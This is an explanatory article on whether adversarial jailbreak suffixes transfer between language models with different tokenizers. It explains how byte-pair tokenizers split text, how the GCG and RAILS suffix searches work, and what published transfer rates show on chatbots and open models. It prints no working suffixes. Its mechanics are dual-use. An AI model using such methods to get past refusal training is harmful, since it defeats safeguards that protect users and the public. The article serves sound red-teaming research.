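# Do adversarial suffixes and jailbreaks transfer between language models with different tokenizers?

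## What are a tokenizer, an adversarial suffix and a transferred attack?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which their developers train to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial suffix is a short, often nonsensical string that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model answer when it would otherwise refuse. Attackers find these strings with an automated search.

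Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran such a search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, using small models whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone could download. The suffixes also worked, at very uneven rates, on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers had never seen. A transferred attack is one that works on a model other than the one used to find it. Transfer is surprising here because language models take in text as pieces rather than as letters or words, and different models cut the same text into different pieces.

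### How a tokenizer splits text

A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or single bytes that a model processes as one unit. Its vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can produce. One tokenizer may have "dogs" as a single token while another splits it into "dog" and "s". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that the choice of tokenizer affects what a model has to learn. A model given "dog" and "s" can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but must learn that "s" marks a plural.

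Most current tokenizers descend from byte-pair encoding, a 1994 data-compression algorithm that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted for translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems at that time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way of handling other words. Byte-pair encoding solves this by building a vocabulary up from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until it reaches the number of merges the developer has set.

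Suppose the training text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, and no pair occurs more often, so the tokenizer first merges it into a new symbol, "es". The next merges produce "est", then "est" joined to an end-of-word mark, then "lo", then "low". To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest", which is not in the training text, becomes "low" and "est".

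Sennrich and colleagues also give the first four merges for a slightly different word list, and they produce different splits of the same two words (the table leaves out the end-of-word mark):

| Word | Five merges learned from low, lower, newest, widest | Four merges learned from low, lowest, newer, wider |
|---|---|---|
| lower | low + e + r | low + er |
| lowest | low + est | low + e + s + t |

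Real tokenizers differ in the same way on a much larger scale. The fourteen that Altıntaş and colleagues compared have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries, for a tokenizer that reads raw bytes, to about 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. GPT-2 has 50,257 and Meta's Llama 3.2 has 128,256. Vocabularies also depend on the training text, so a typing error that is common on the web may be a single token in one vocabulary and several in another. Tokenizers can also apply different rules before any merging. GPT-4's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, while that of Alibaba's Qwen 3 splits them into single digits. Some developers reuse an existing tokenizer, as Meta did with GPT-2's for its OPT models, so two models from different companies can split text identically.

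Twelve of the fourteen tokenizers can fall back on single bytes when no multi-byte token matches the text, so a gibberish string found on one model can nearly always be encoded in some form by another model's tokenizer.

After splitting the text, the tokenizer replaces each token with a number, its position in the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a list of values called an embedding, which the network uses in its computations. Each model learns its own embeddings during training. Token number 1,000 may stand for unrelated strings in two different models. Even if both vocabularies contain "dog", the models learn its embedding separately, and the values need not match. To get fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, Altıntaş and colleagues had to build a combined vocabulary so that shared tokens would start training with the same embedding. Models from separate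 companies don't share these starting values.

### Refusal training and the ways round it

Language models learn from web text that contains a good deal of harmful material, and a model trained only to continue text can reproduce it. Developers therefore train the model further, a step called fine-tuning, to decline harmful requests. Zou and colleagues (2023) describe this as an after-the-fact repair of a model that remains capable of producing the harmful content. The resulting chatbot declines direct requests for such content, but other wordings may still elicit it.

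A jailbreak is any input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand as elaborate scenarios, which took effort, and Zou and colleagues noted that providers could often patch them easily. Many automated methods have since appeared. To understand how tokenizers matter, it helps to sort these methods by what they do to the text.

A suffix search adds a string to an unchanged request, choosing the string token by token to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from 2023. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats GCG as the representative token-level attack.

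Other attacks rewrite or misspell the request itself. Best-of-N makes random changes to individual characters and tries many versions until one works. Other methods encode the request or translate it into a language that safety training covers poorly. *Snare* (2026) argues that jailbreaks based on encoding and disguise quickly lose their effect once developers update their safety mechanisms, but the paper proposes a defence against suffixes, and stressing the suffix threat helps its case.

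Some jailbreaks use persuasion in plain language instead of odd strings. In PAIR, a second language model writes a prompt in ordinary sentences and revises it based on the target's response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests GCG, Best-of-N and PAIR, and its results affect how far we can trust the success rates of all three.

### Counting a transferred attack

GCG needs white-box access, which means the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change in the input would change the output. The companies behind most commercial chatbots allow only black-box access, in which a user sends text and receives text. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets around this by searching for a suffix on an open model, the source model, and then trying the resulting suffix on a different model, the target model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*,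 likewise distinguish transfer attacks from direct attacks, where the source and target are the same system.

The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attack draws a harmful answer. A person, a simple rule or another model judges whether each answer is harmful. The transfer rate is the attack success rate on a target model that was not used to search for the attack. If a suffix found using model A gets harmful answers from model B on 30 of 100 requests, the transfer rate is 30%.

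Whether an attack counts as transferred depends partly on the number of attempts, because chatbots answer with some randomness. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found studies that compared an "at least once" rate with a single-try rate as though they measured the same thing. They also sent 160 published test requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Some of those requests were hardly harmful, which inflates the figure. Still, a transfer rate is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how often the target complies without the suffix.

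Judges also make errors, and estimates of their error rate differ. On 100 prompts and responses in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three expert annotators reached 95% agreement and GPT-4 reached 88%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested automated judges on 596 human-labeled answers and found them much less reliable. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

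*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automated judges with 6,642 human-checked labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The labels used a five-step scale from refusal to full compliance, with the third step and above counted as harmful. This result needs some care, because the human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. Judges may still be unreliable on attacks, because they are usually validated on ordinary answers and a jailbroken model often produces garbled ones.

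For transfer the worst case is a judge whose errors vary from one target to the next. If *r* is the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected measured rate is

measured rate = *h* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. One system scores 60% and the other 46%. The judge would produce the first score if, for instance, it caught 90% of successes and wrongly counted 30% of failures as successes, and the second if it caught 76% of successes and wrongly counted 16% of failures. A 14-point gap between two targets can thus come entirely from the judge. Suffix attacks may be especially prone to this problem, since they suspect that nonsense strings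 make models give confused answers that judges then count as harmful.

### Where the idea of transfer comes from

Researchers saw attacks transfer between image-recognition models long before today's chatbots. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made hardly noticeable changes to images that a network had classified correctly, and the network then got them wrong. The same changes could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed both the weakness and its transfer to the largely linear way such networks respond to input. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to train a substitute model, find attacks on it and use them against commercial classifiers, with misclassification rates of 96% for Amazon's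 and 89% for Google's after only 800 queries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of examples that transfer at anything from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. All these image models took the same kind of input, a grid of pixels, so this work had no equivalent of a difference in tokenizers.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. With white-box access to one model, they searched for short token sequences that would push it towards a chosen output when attached to any input from a dataset. In one experiment, the models answered questions about a paragraph. The source model read the text word by word, while two of the targets built their representation of each word from its characters. For "why" questions, the trigger produced the attackers'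 chosen answer 31.6% of the time on the source model and 49.7% and 20.6% of the time on the two character-based targets. Inserting the chosen answer without the searched words around it gave 12.9% and 0% on those targets, so the searched words contributed to the effect. The effect was weaker for other question types. One target gave the chosen answer to "when" questions 31.4% of the time, but inserting the answer alone gave 26.5%, and on "who" questions the trigger worked on the same target only 4.2% of the time. A separate trigger for the text generator GPT-2 worked almost as well on a larger version as on the smaller one it came from, but those two share a tokenizer.

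This is early evidence that an attack can transfer between models that read text in different ways. The transfer has an easy explanation, though, because the models for each task had learned from the same dataset. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Wallace and colleagues found that the best triggers were largely words that happened to occur with one particular label in the training data. Any model trained on that data would learn that association, whatever its tokenizer. The paper left open whether a trigger could transfer between models with different training data.

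It is harder to explain why a suffix would work on a chatbot from a rival company. The companies' training texts surely overlap, but each company collects its own and does its own refusal training. The suffix search also runs entirely inside the source model, choosing tokens from that model's vocabulary for the effect their embeddings have in its network. To try the suffix on another model, the attacker has to write it out as plain text, so only the characters carry over. The target's tokenizer then splits those characters again and may turn a single token "est" into "e", "s" and "t". The target uses its own embedding for each piece, and the search never used those embeddings.

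## What happens to a suffix when it reaches a model with another tokenizer?

The search for an adversarial suffix depends heavily on the source model's tokenizer, but splitting the finished suffix with another tokenizer often changes it less than that dependence would suggest.

### Where the vocabulary enters the search

In greedy coordinate gradient, Zou and colleagues measure how close a suffix is to working by the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing and restating the request. For a request about baking bread, that opening could be "Sure, here is how to bake bread". They reason that a model that has begun this way will probably go on to answer. The opening restates the request because a search that aimed only for a first word of agreement might find a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would then agree to something else.

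A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones in place. If *x* is the request with its suffix and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the opening, the quantity that the search tries to reduce, called the loss, is

*L*(*x*) = −log [ p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁) ]

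Suppose the opening has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.04, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 3.2. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.9 raises the product to 0.36 and lowers the loss to about 1.0. The source model's tokenizer already affects this loss because it determines which tokens make up the opening.

The tokenizer matters more when the search chooses the suffix. Any token in the vocabulary can fill any position, so trying every replacement at a single position would take 32,000 runs of Llama 2 or about 152,000 of Qwen. GCG avoids this by using a gradient to estimate how the loss would respond to small changes in the input.

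Tokens are discrete, though, and a gradient can only be computed with respect to something that varies continuously. GCG therefore represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model's embedding table has one row per vocabulary entry, so multiplying the vector by the table gives the token's embedding, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) sets out. The gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector also has one entry per vocabulary token. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the gradient for a whole suffix as a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry.

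Each entry combines two things that belong to the source model alone. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at some position, and *E*(*v*) is the embedding of token *v*, the entry for *v* is the dot product *E*(*v*) · *g*. Replacing the current token *a* with *v* then changes the loss by approximately

[ *E*(*v*) − *E*(*a*) ] · *g*

Two-number embeddings are enough to show the calculation, though real ones contain thousands of numbers. Let *g* be (0.5, −1), and let the current token be "cup", with embedding (1, 0). Its entry is its dot product with *g*, which is 0.5. The token "tea" has embedding (1, 2) and an entry of −1.5, while "pot" has embedding (2, −1) and an entry of 2. Replacing "cup" with "tea" is therefore estimated to lower the loss by 2, and replacing it with "pot" to raise the loss by 1.5, so "tea" goes on the shortlist. Another model has different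 embeddings for these words and a different *g*, so "pot" might have the lower entry there.

The estimate can be poor because swapping one token for another is not a small change. GCG therefore runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted replacements, calculates the actual loss for each and keeps the best. It then repeats this from the new suffix.

### Combining several models in one search

A suffix found using one request and one model may work only on that request and model. To find suffixes that work more widely, Zou and colleagues search across many requests and several models at once. They scale the gradients to a common length, add them up and use the sum to choose promising replacement tokens. They note that this works without difficulty when the models use the same tokenizer. Their source models, Vicuna and Guanaco, both descend from Meta's Llama, so entry 1,000 of every gradient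 refers to the same token.

If two models have different tokenizers, summing their gradients is meaningless. The gradient for one position has 32,000 entries on Llama 2 and 151,643 on Qwen, and entries with the same index can stand for unrelated strings. An attacker could match the strings that appear in both vocabularies, but the tokenizers may still split the current suffix into different numbers of tokens, so that the fifth token in one model covers different characters from the fifth in the other.

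Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran into this limit in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They wanted to search on pairs of models trained for safety using comparisons between better and worse answers, and they had two such models from each of the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Because Gemma and Starling do not use Llama 2's tokenizer, the researchers could only pair models within a family, which left three of the fifteen possible pairs. Their study therefore could not test whether searching across families produces suffixes that transfer better.

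Gradients are hard to combine across models with different tokenizers, but losses can be added because each is a single number, whatever the size of the vocabulary. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) uses this in a search method called RAILS, which makes random token changes to a suffix and needs only the scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities. Each source model splits the candidate text with its own tokenizer and returns a loss. RAILS adds these losses, giving more weight to models that the suffix has not yet jailbroken, and keeps the candidate with the lowest total.

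RAILS searches without gradients, so it can use any mix of tokenizers. On Llama 2, the lack of gradients made little difference. With equal computing budgets and one attempt per request, a stripped-down version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, each with a margin of error of four to five points. The full version reached 80%, but it also keeps a varied set of candidates and makes several attempts, so that result is not a direct comparison of the two search methods.

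A suffix search can be limited to one vocabulary, as GCG's is, or work across several. Either way, the attacker has to deliver the suffix as text.

### From tokens to text and back

GCG changes token IDs directly and sometimes finds token sequences that no typed text would produce. Such a sequence changes when it is converted to text and tokenized again, even if the source and target are the same model. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, addresses this problem.

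*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a tokenizer as two functions, one that encodes text into tokens and one that decodes tokens back into text. Encoding a text and then decoding the result always returns the original text. Decoding a sequence of tokens and then encoding the result may return a different sequence, because many sequences spell the same text and the tokenizer produces only one of them. Vieira and colleagues call that sequence canonical and the others noncanonical. Noncanonical sequences never occur in the tokenized training data.

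If a search on model A finds the token sequence *t*, then

- model A receives encodeA(decodeA(*t*)) when the attacker sends it the suffix as text;
- model B receives encodeB(decodeA(*t*)).

Neither has to equal *t*.

Two small invented tokenizers show both changes. Each starts with the seven distinct letters in "hot steam" as its tokens. It first splits the phrase at the space, which this example leaves out, and then applies the following merges in order.

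- Tokenizer A: s + t, e + a, ea + m, h + o, ho + t
- Tokenizer B: o + t, t + e, a + m, te + am

Tokenizer A splits "steam" into letters, then joins "s" and "t", then "e" and "a", and then "ea" and "m", which gives "st" and "eam". Tokenizer B joins "t" and "e", then "a" and "m", and then "te" and "am", which gives "s" and "team". Suppose a search on model A ends with the four tokens "hot", "st", "ea" and "m". All four are in A's vocabulary, so the search can use them and calculate a loss for the sequence.

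| Stage | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Sequence found by the search on model A | hot · st · ea · m |
| Same text after A's own tokenizer splits it | hot · st · eam |
| Same text after B's tokenizer splits it | h · ot · s · team |

Model A's tokenizer always joins "ea" and "m", so the model never receives the sequence for which the search calculated the loss. Model B receives four tokens, none of which A's tokenizer would have used. A's vocabulary allows 18 spellings of "hot steam", only one of which is canonical. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that the number of possible spellings grows exponentially with the length of the text.

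Real tokenizers do the same, sometimes less predictably. Vieira and colleagues give examples from GPT-2, where re-encoding the text of the tokens "th" and "e" gives the single token "the". The tokens "Th" and "ing" come back as "T" and "hing", which is no shorter and looks less natural. "Th" followed by "inging" comes back as three tokens instead of two. Because the tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, it does not always produce the longest match or the fewest tokens.

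Such changes are rare in ordinary text. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) reports that when a text model's output was decoded and encoded again, 99.5% of the tokens stayed the same. If each token independently had that chance of staying the same, about one in ten sequences of 20 tokens would contain a change.

Candidates in a suffix search change far more often. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, *AdversariaLLM* found that a standard implementation discards 54.7% of candidates because their tokens change when decoded and encoded again. GCG forms each candidate by replacing one token in the current suffix, and that one replacement often creates a sequence the tokenizer would never produce.

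Most implementations of GCG filter out such candidates, but the usual filter checks the suffix by itself. In a real conversation, the suffix sits between the request and the fixed text that the chat software adds to mark the end of the user's message. Tokens can merge across these borders. For example, tokenizer A splits "tea" at the end of a request into "t" and "ea". If the suffix begins with the token "m" and follows without a space, the text becomes "team", which the tokenizer splits into "t" and "eam". The suffix loses its first token, and the last token of the request changes from "ea" to "eam".

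*AdversariaLLM* tokenizes the whole conversation at once and compares the result with the intended token sequence. This raised the share of discarded candidates from 54.7% to 56.4%. The average increase is small, but it affected 94% of runs, and in some runs up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filter were unreachable. Combined with other corrections, such as fixes to misplaced spaces and end-of-turn markers, the stricter check raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models. Because the changes were applied together, the filter's share of that gain is unknown.

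A researcher who has the source model's weights can feed it the exact token sequence that the search found, but the target gets text. If the suffix works on the source and fails on the target, it might also have failed on the source if sent as text, because the source's own tokenizer might have split it into different tokens. For a fair comparison, both models have to receive text.

The text bordering the suffix also changes from one target to the next, because each developer wraps the user's message in different fixed wording. A suffix that begins and ends with a space is less vulnerable to this change, at least in models whose tokens do not run across spaces. *Broken Tokens?* describes this as the normal behaviour of byte-pair encoding. A given tokenizer then always splits a word surrounded by spaces in the same way, so a difference in how two tokenizers split one word does not affect the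 next.

A model can still read text that is split into tokens in an unfamiliar way. *Broken Tokens?* compared models' performance on ordinary tasks using canonical and noncanonical splits of the same inputs, and concluded that models are robust to the change. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) qualifies this conclusion, as its title indicates. But a suffix may be more fragile than an ordinary sentence. A model can use the surrounding words to work out that "s" and "team" spell "steam", but a nonsense string provides little context, and the search selected that string for its effect on one network.

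### How much real tokenizers disagree

In the invented example, none of the tokens stayed the same from A to B. Nurlanov and colleagues measured what happens with real tokenizers, using those of Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen, Baichuan 2 and Gemini Pro, and the one shared by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The vocabularies range from 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 to 256,000 for Gemini Pro.

Vocabulary overlap is the share of one tokenizer's tokens that also exist in another's vocabulary. In symbols, if *V*A and *V*B are the two vocabularies, the overlap from A to B is

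| *V*A ∩ *V*B | / | *V*A |

The overlap between two vocabularies depends on the direction of comparison, because a small vocabulary may lie almost entirely within a large one that has many additional entries. The overlap averages 49.0% over all 30 ordered pairs of the six tokenizers.

The researchers then took suffixes that RAILS had found, split each of them with all six tokenizers and calculated the same kind of share for the tokens that actually occurred. For suffixes found on a single model the average was 81.1%, and for suffixes found on several models at once it was 84.0%. A few of the pairs show how far the two measures can differ:

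| From → to | Vocabulary overlap | Suffix token overlap, one source model | Suffix token overlap, several source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → GPT-3.5/4 | 54% | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5/4 → Llama 2 | 14% | 79% | 81% |
| Gemini Pro → Llama 2 | 9% | 85% | 87% |
| Llama 2 → Gemini Pro | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5/4 → Llama 3 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5/4 → Qwen | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Baichuan 2 → Llama 2 | 10% | 54% | 66% |

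Only 9% of Gemini Pro's vocabulary exists in Llama 2's, but 85% to 87% of the tokens that Gemini Pro uses for these suffixes also appear when Llama 2 splits them. The figures differ because vocabulary overlap counts every entry equally, including pieces of words from dozens of languages and strings that occur mostly in code. A suffix of about 20 tokens uses only a tiny part of the vocabulary, and the RAILS suffixes consist largely of whole or partial English words and punctuation.

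Tokenizers tend to share common pieces of text and differ mainly in rarer ones, even when developers train them separately. One reason is that many use the same method, byte-pair encoding. Vieira and colleagues list it for GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Gemma, Mistral's models, the first three generations of Llama and the first two of Claude. Another reason is that pairs such as "th" are frequent in any large collection of English text.

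Two tokenizers can share a token and still split the same text differently. Tokenizers A and B share all seven single letters, which make up 58% of A's vocabulary and 64% of B's, but their splits of "hot steam" have no token in common. The order of the merges also affects the split. Nurlanov and colleagues had to measure the overlap on real suffixes to find that it was high, and it could well be lower for a string in another alphabet.

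These averages are high partly because three of the six tokenizers are closely related. Llama 3's vocabulary contains all of GPT-3.5/4's, and Qwen's contains 99% of it, so the three split the suffixes almost identically. Leaving out the six ordered pairs among them lowers the average vocabulary overlap from 49.0% to 40.4%, and the suffix averages from 81.1% to 76.4% and from 84.0% to 80.0%. The suffix averages are still much higher than the average vocabulary overlap.

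The suffix averages also include pairs in which neither model was a source, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. So they measure how much the six tokenizers agree on these strings, which is slightly different from how much of a suffix's tokenization is preserved from source to target. They also count the tokens two splits share without checking whether those tokens are in the same positions.

Nurlanov and colleagues interpret the rise from 81.1% to 84.0% as a sign that searching on several models finds adversarial patterns that hold across vocabularies. The difference is small, they give no margin of error for it, and most of it comes from Baichuan 2's tokenizer. Without Baichuan 2, the two averages are about 88% and 89%. Baichuan 2 splits the suffixes into more tokens than the others do. It averages 27.0 tokens for suffixes found on one model and 23.9 for those found on several, while Llama 2 averages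 about 20 for both. A search across tokenizers may still favour strings that split the same way everywhere, since each candidate has to work under every source model's tokenizer, but these figures are weak evidence for that.

The vocabulary figures for Llama 2 are also slightly inconsistent. Gemini Pro's vocabulary contains 85% of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, or about 27,000, but the 9% of Gemini Pro's 256,000 tokens reported as shared with Llama 2 is only about 23,000. Tokenizers mark spaces differently, and a difference in how the researchers matched such tokens might explain the gap, which is too small to change the overall conclusion.

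With these reservations, the measurements suggest that Zou and colleagues (2023) overstated how differently the tokenizers split text. They found it surprising that suffixes transferred even to models that use "completely different tokens to represent the same text". Their main source model, Vicuna, has a Llama tokenizer, and their targets included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the suffixes from RAILS, about 85% of the tokens are the same under Llama 2's tokenizer and the GPT-3.5/4 tokenizer. The overlap may be lower for GCG's suffixes, which may contain odder fragments.

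Even if both models split a suffix into the same tokens, that does not by itself explain why the suffix works on the target. Each model has its own embedding for a token such as "hot". The search shortlisted "hot" using a dot product of the source model's embedding and gradient, both of which differ in the target.

The same is true of two models that share a tokenizer but were trained separately. Zou and colleagues note that attacks that search directly among embeddings cannot be combined across models the way GCG attacks can, even when the vocabularies match. A shared tokenizer guarantees that the target gets the same pieces in the same order, but whether those pieces have a similar effect depends on what the two networks have learned. Vicuna is a special case because its developers started from Llama's trained weights, so it began with Llama's embeddings as well as its vocabulary.

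### The tokenizers of 2026 models

All six tokenizers in the comparison belong to models from 2024 or earlier. Public information about the tokenizers of newer commercial models is mostly token counts, which developers document because they charge by the token.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 an updated tokenizer in April 2026 and said the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that, as far as he could tell, this was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that another developer, Abhishek Ray, found 1.325 times as many tokens on average for material from real programming sessions and 1.47 times as many for technical documentation, which is above Anthropic's range.

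Claude Sonnet 5 also has a new tokenizer, which produces approximately 30% more tokens than Claude Sonnet 4.6's for the same text, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by Willison. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 has the same tokenizer as Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Anthropic describes token counts as roughly unchanged across Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which suggests that all three share a tokenizer.

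The company behind a model is therefore a poor guide to its tokenizer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both come from Anthropic but will often split the same suffix into different tokens, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 split it into the same ones. GPT-4 and Llama 3 come from rival companies, yet they split the suffixes from RAILS almost identically.

Token counts can reveal that two tokenizers differ, but they cannot show where each one splits the text. The invented tokenizers A and B both split "steam" into two tokens, but the two splits have no token in common. Published limits are even less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once) of 1,050,000 tokens, which is compatible with any vocabulary. Calculating an overlap like the ones Nurlanov and colleagues report requires the vocabulary itself, and predicting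 how a given suffix will split also requires the merge rules.

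## How often have suffixes carried over between models?

Published transfer rates for adversarial suffixes range from 0% to 99%. Part of this spread reflects real differences between models, since some resist suffixes that easily break others. Much of the rest comes from how each study judged success, which models it targeted, and how many attempts it allowed.

### The 2023 results on commercial chatbots

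The best-known rates come from Zou and colleagues, who ran three searches for suffixes, each with 25 harmful requests. Two searches used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and differed only in their random seed. The third added two sizes of Guanaco. The researchers then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests, so a suffix had to work on new requests as well as on a new model.

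Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 gave a harmful answer to 1.8% of the requests, and to 5.7% when an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" followed the request. The better of the two Vicuna suffixes raised the rate to 34.3%, and the suffix from all four source models raised it to 47.4%. GPT-4 complied more often without a suffix, at 8.0% for the request alone and 13.1% with the instruction. The same Vicuna suffix raised its rate to 34.5%, and the four-model suffix raised it to 29.1%.

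Without a suffix, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 answered none of the requests. The better Vicuna suffix worked on 2.6% of requests for Claude 1, none for Claude 2 and 31.7% for PaLM 2. With the four-model suffix, the rates were 37.6%, 1.8% and 36.1%. Guanaco has the same tokenizer as Vicuna, so the rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6% without any change in the search vocabulary. There was only one four-model run, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

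The headline figures are higher because they combine several suffixes. Zou and colleagues joined the three suffixes into a fourth, longer one, then tried the four in turn on each request until one succeeded. The success rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 47.9% for Claude 1, 66.0% for PaLM 2 and 2.1% (8 of 388 requests) for Claude 2. PaLM 2 had many more chances than the others to give a harmful answer, because the researchers drew eight answers from it for each suffix, or up to 32 per request, and counted a success if any one of them was harmful.

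The long suffix alone reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, lower than the short suffixes, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification. A longer search did not always improve transfer. In the four-model run, the transfer rate rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models kept decreasing slightly.

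The paper gives more than one version of its main result. Its overview reports rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while its introduction reports "up to 84%" for the two models together. The figures of 86.6% and 46.9% are safer to use because the paper explains how they were counted.

### Thirteen open models

In 2024 Meade and colleagues tested whether such suffixes work on language models in general. They used three sets of source models from the 2023 study: Vicuna 7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. For each set they searched for three suffixes, tried them on 13 open models and averaged the results across the three. They judged the answers with Llama Guard, a model trained to label answers as harmful or harmless.

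The study measured the gain from a suffix as the attack success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, with negative differences set to zero. The subtraction matters for a model like Koala 7B, which complied with 32% of the requests without a suffix. A plain success rate would count those answers as successes for the suffix.

Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those found using only Vicuna models had some effect on Guanaco 7B. The suffixes had little or no effect on OpenChat 3.5. The mean gain was zero on Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and Starling 7B beta. These three models had refused every request sent without a suffix, so a gain of zero means that Llama Guard flagged none of each model's 225 answers (nine suffixes on 25 requests). The researchers had used the same 25 requests to find the suffixes, which should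 have made success easier than in the 2023 test.

They then searched for suffixes directly on six resistant models, individually and in same-family pairs, to see whether these suffixes would transfer better. None of the nine sets of source models produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes from Llama 2 7B Chat did not work on the 13B version, or vice versa, although the two models share a tokenizer.

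Some of these searches hardly worked even on the source model. Suffixes found on Llama 2 13B Chat had an average gain of 4 percentage points on that same model. A suffix that fails on its own source is a poor test of transfer, so this negative result partly reflects how hard the search was. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after at most 24 hours, and they claim that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes for these models, not that none exist.

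### Preference training and imitation

The developers of all three models with zero gain had trained them for safety with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Vicuna and Koala had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. If the examples include refusals, the model also learns to refuse.

Meade and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to resist suffixes by imitating another model. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat. Without a suffix, the copy was nearly as safe as the original. Across five sets of harmful requests, Llama Guard flagged an average of 0.2% of the copy's answers and none of the original's. However, a suffix search broke the copy within the first few steps, while the original was slow and difficult to break. The two models have the same tokenizer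 and the same base model, so the difference must come from their later training.

The researchers took suffixes from 21 source sets and looked at the best result on each target model. Even the best set had almost no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling 7B beta, but suffixes transferred considerably to fine-tuned models such as Koala 7B. The researchers consider a gain of about 20 points substantial for a transferred suffix, since most suffixes gain about 50 points or less on the model they came from.

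There are exceptions in both directions. OpenChat 3.5 resisted suffixes despite having had only fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 had preference training but is one of the easiest targets on record, a result that Meade and colleagues reproduced. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether suffixes worked on new requests to the same model. Of four models, the suffixes worked most often on Qwen 2.5 3B, which had preference training, ahead of Vicuna 13B, which had not. Their comparison leaves out requests that a model answers without a suffix, which probably makes Vicuna look more resistant than it is by excluding the requests where it is weakest. Still, "preference-optimised" covers anything from light to very thorough safety training, and by itself it predicts resistance only roughly.

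### Why the two studies report such different rates

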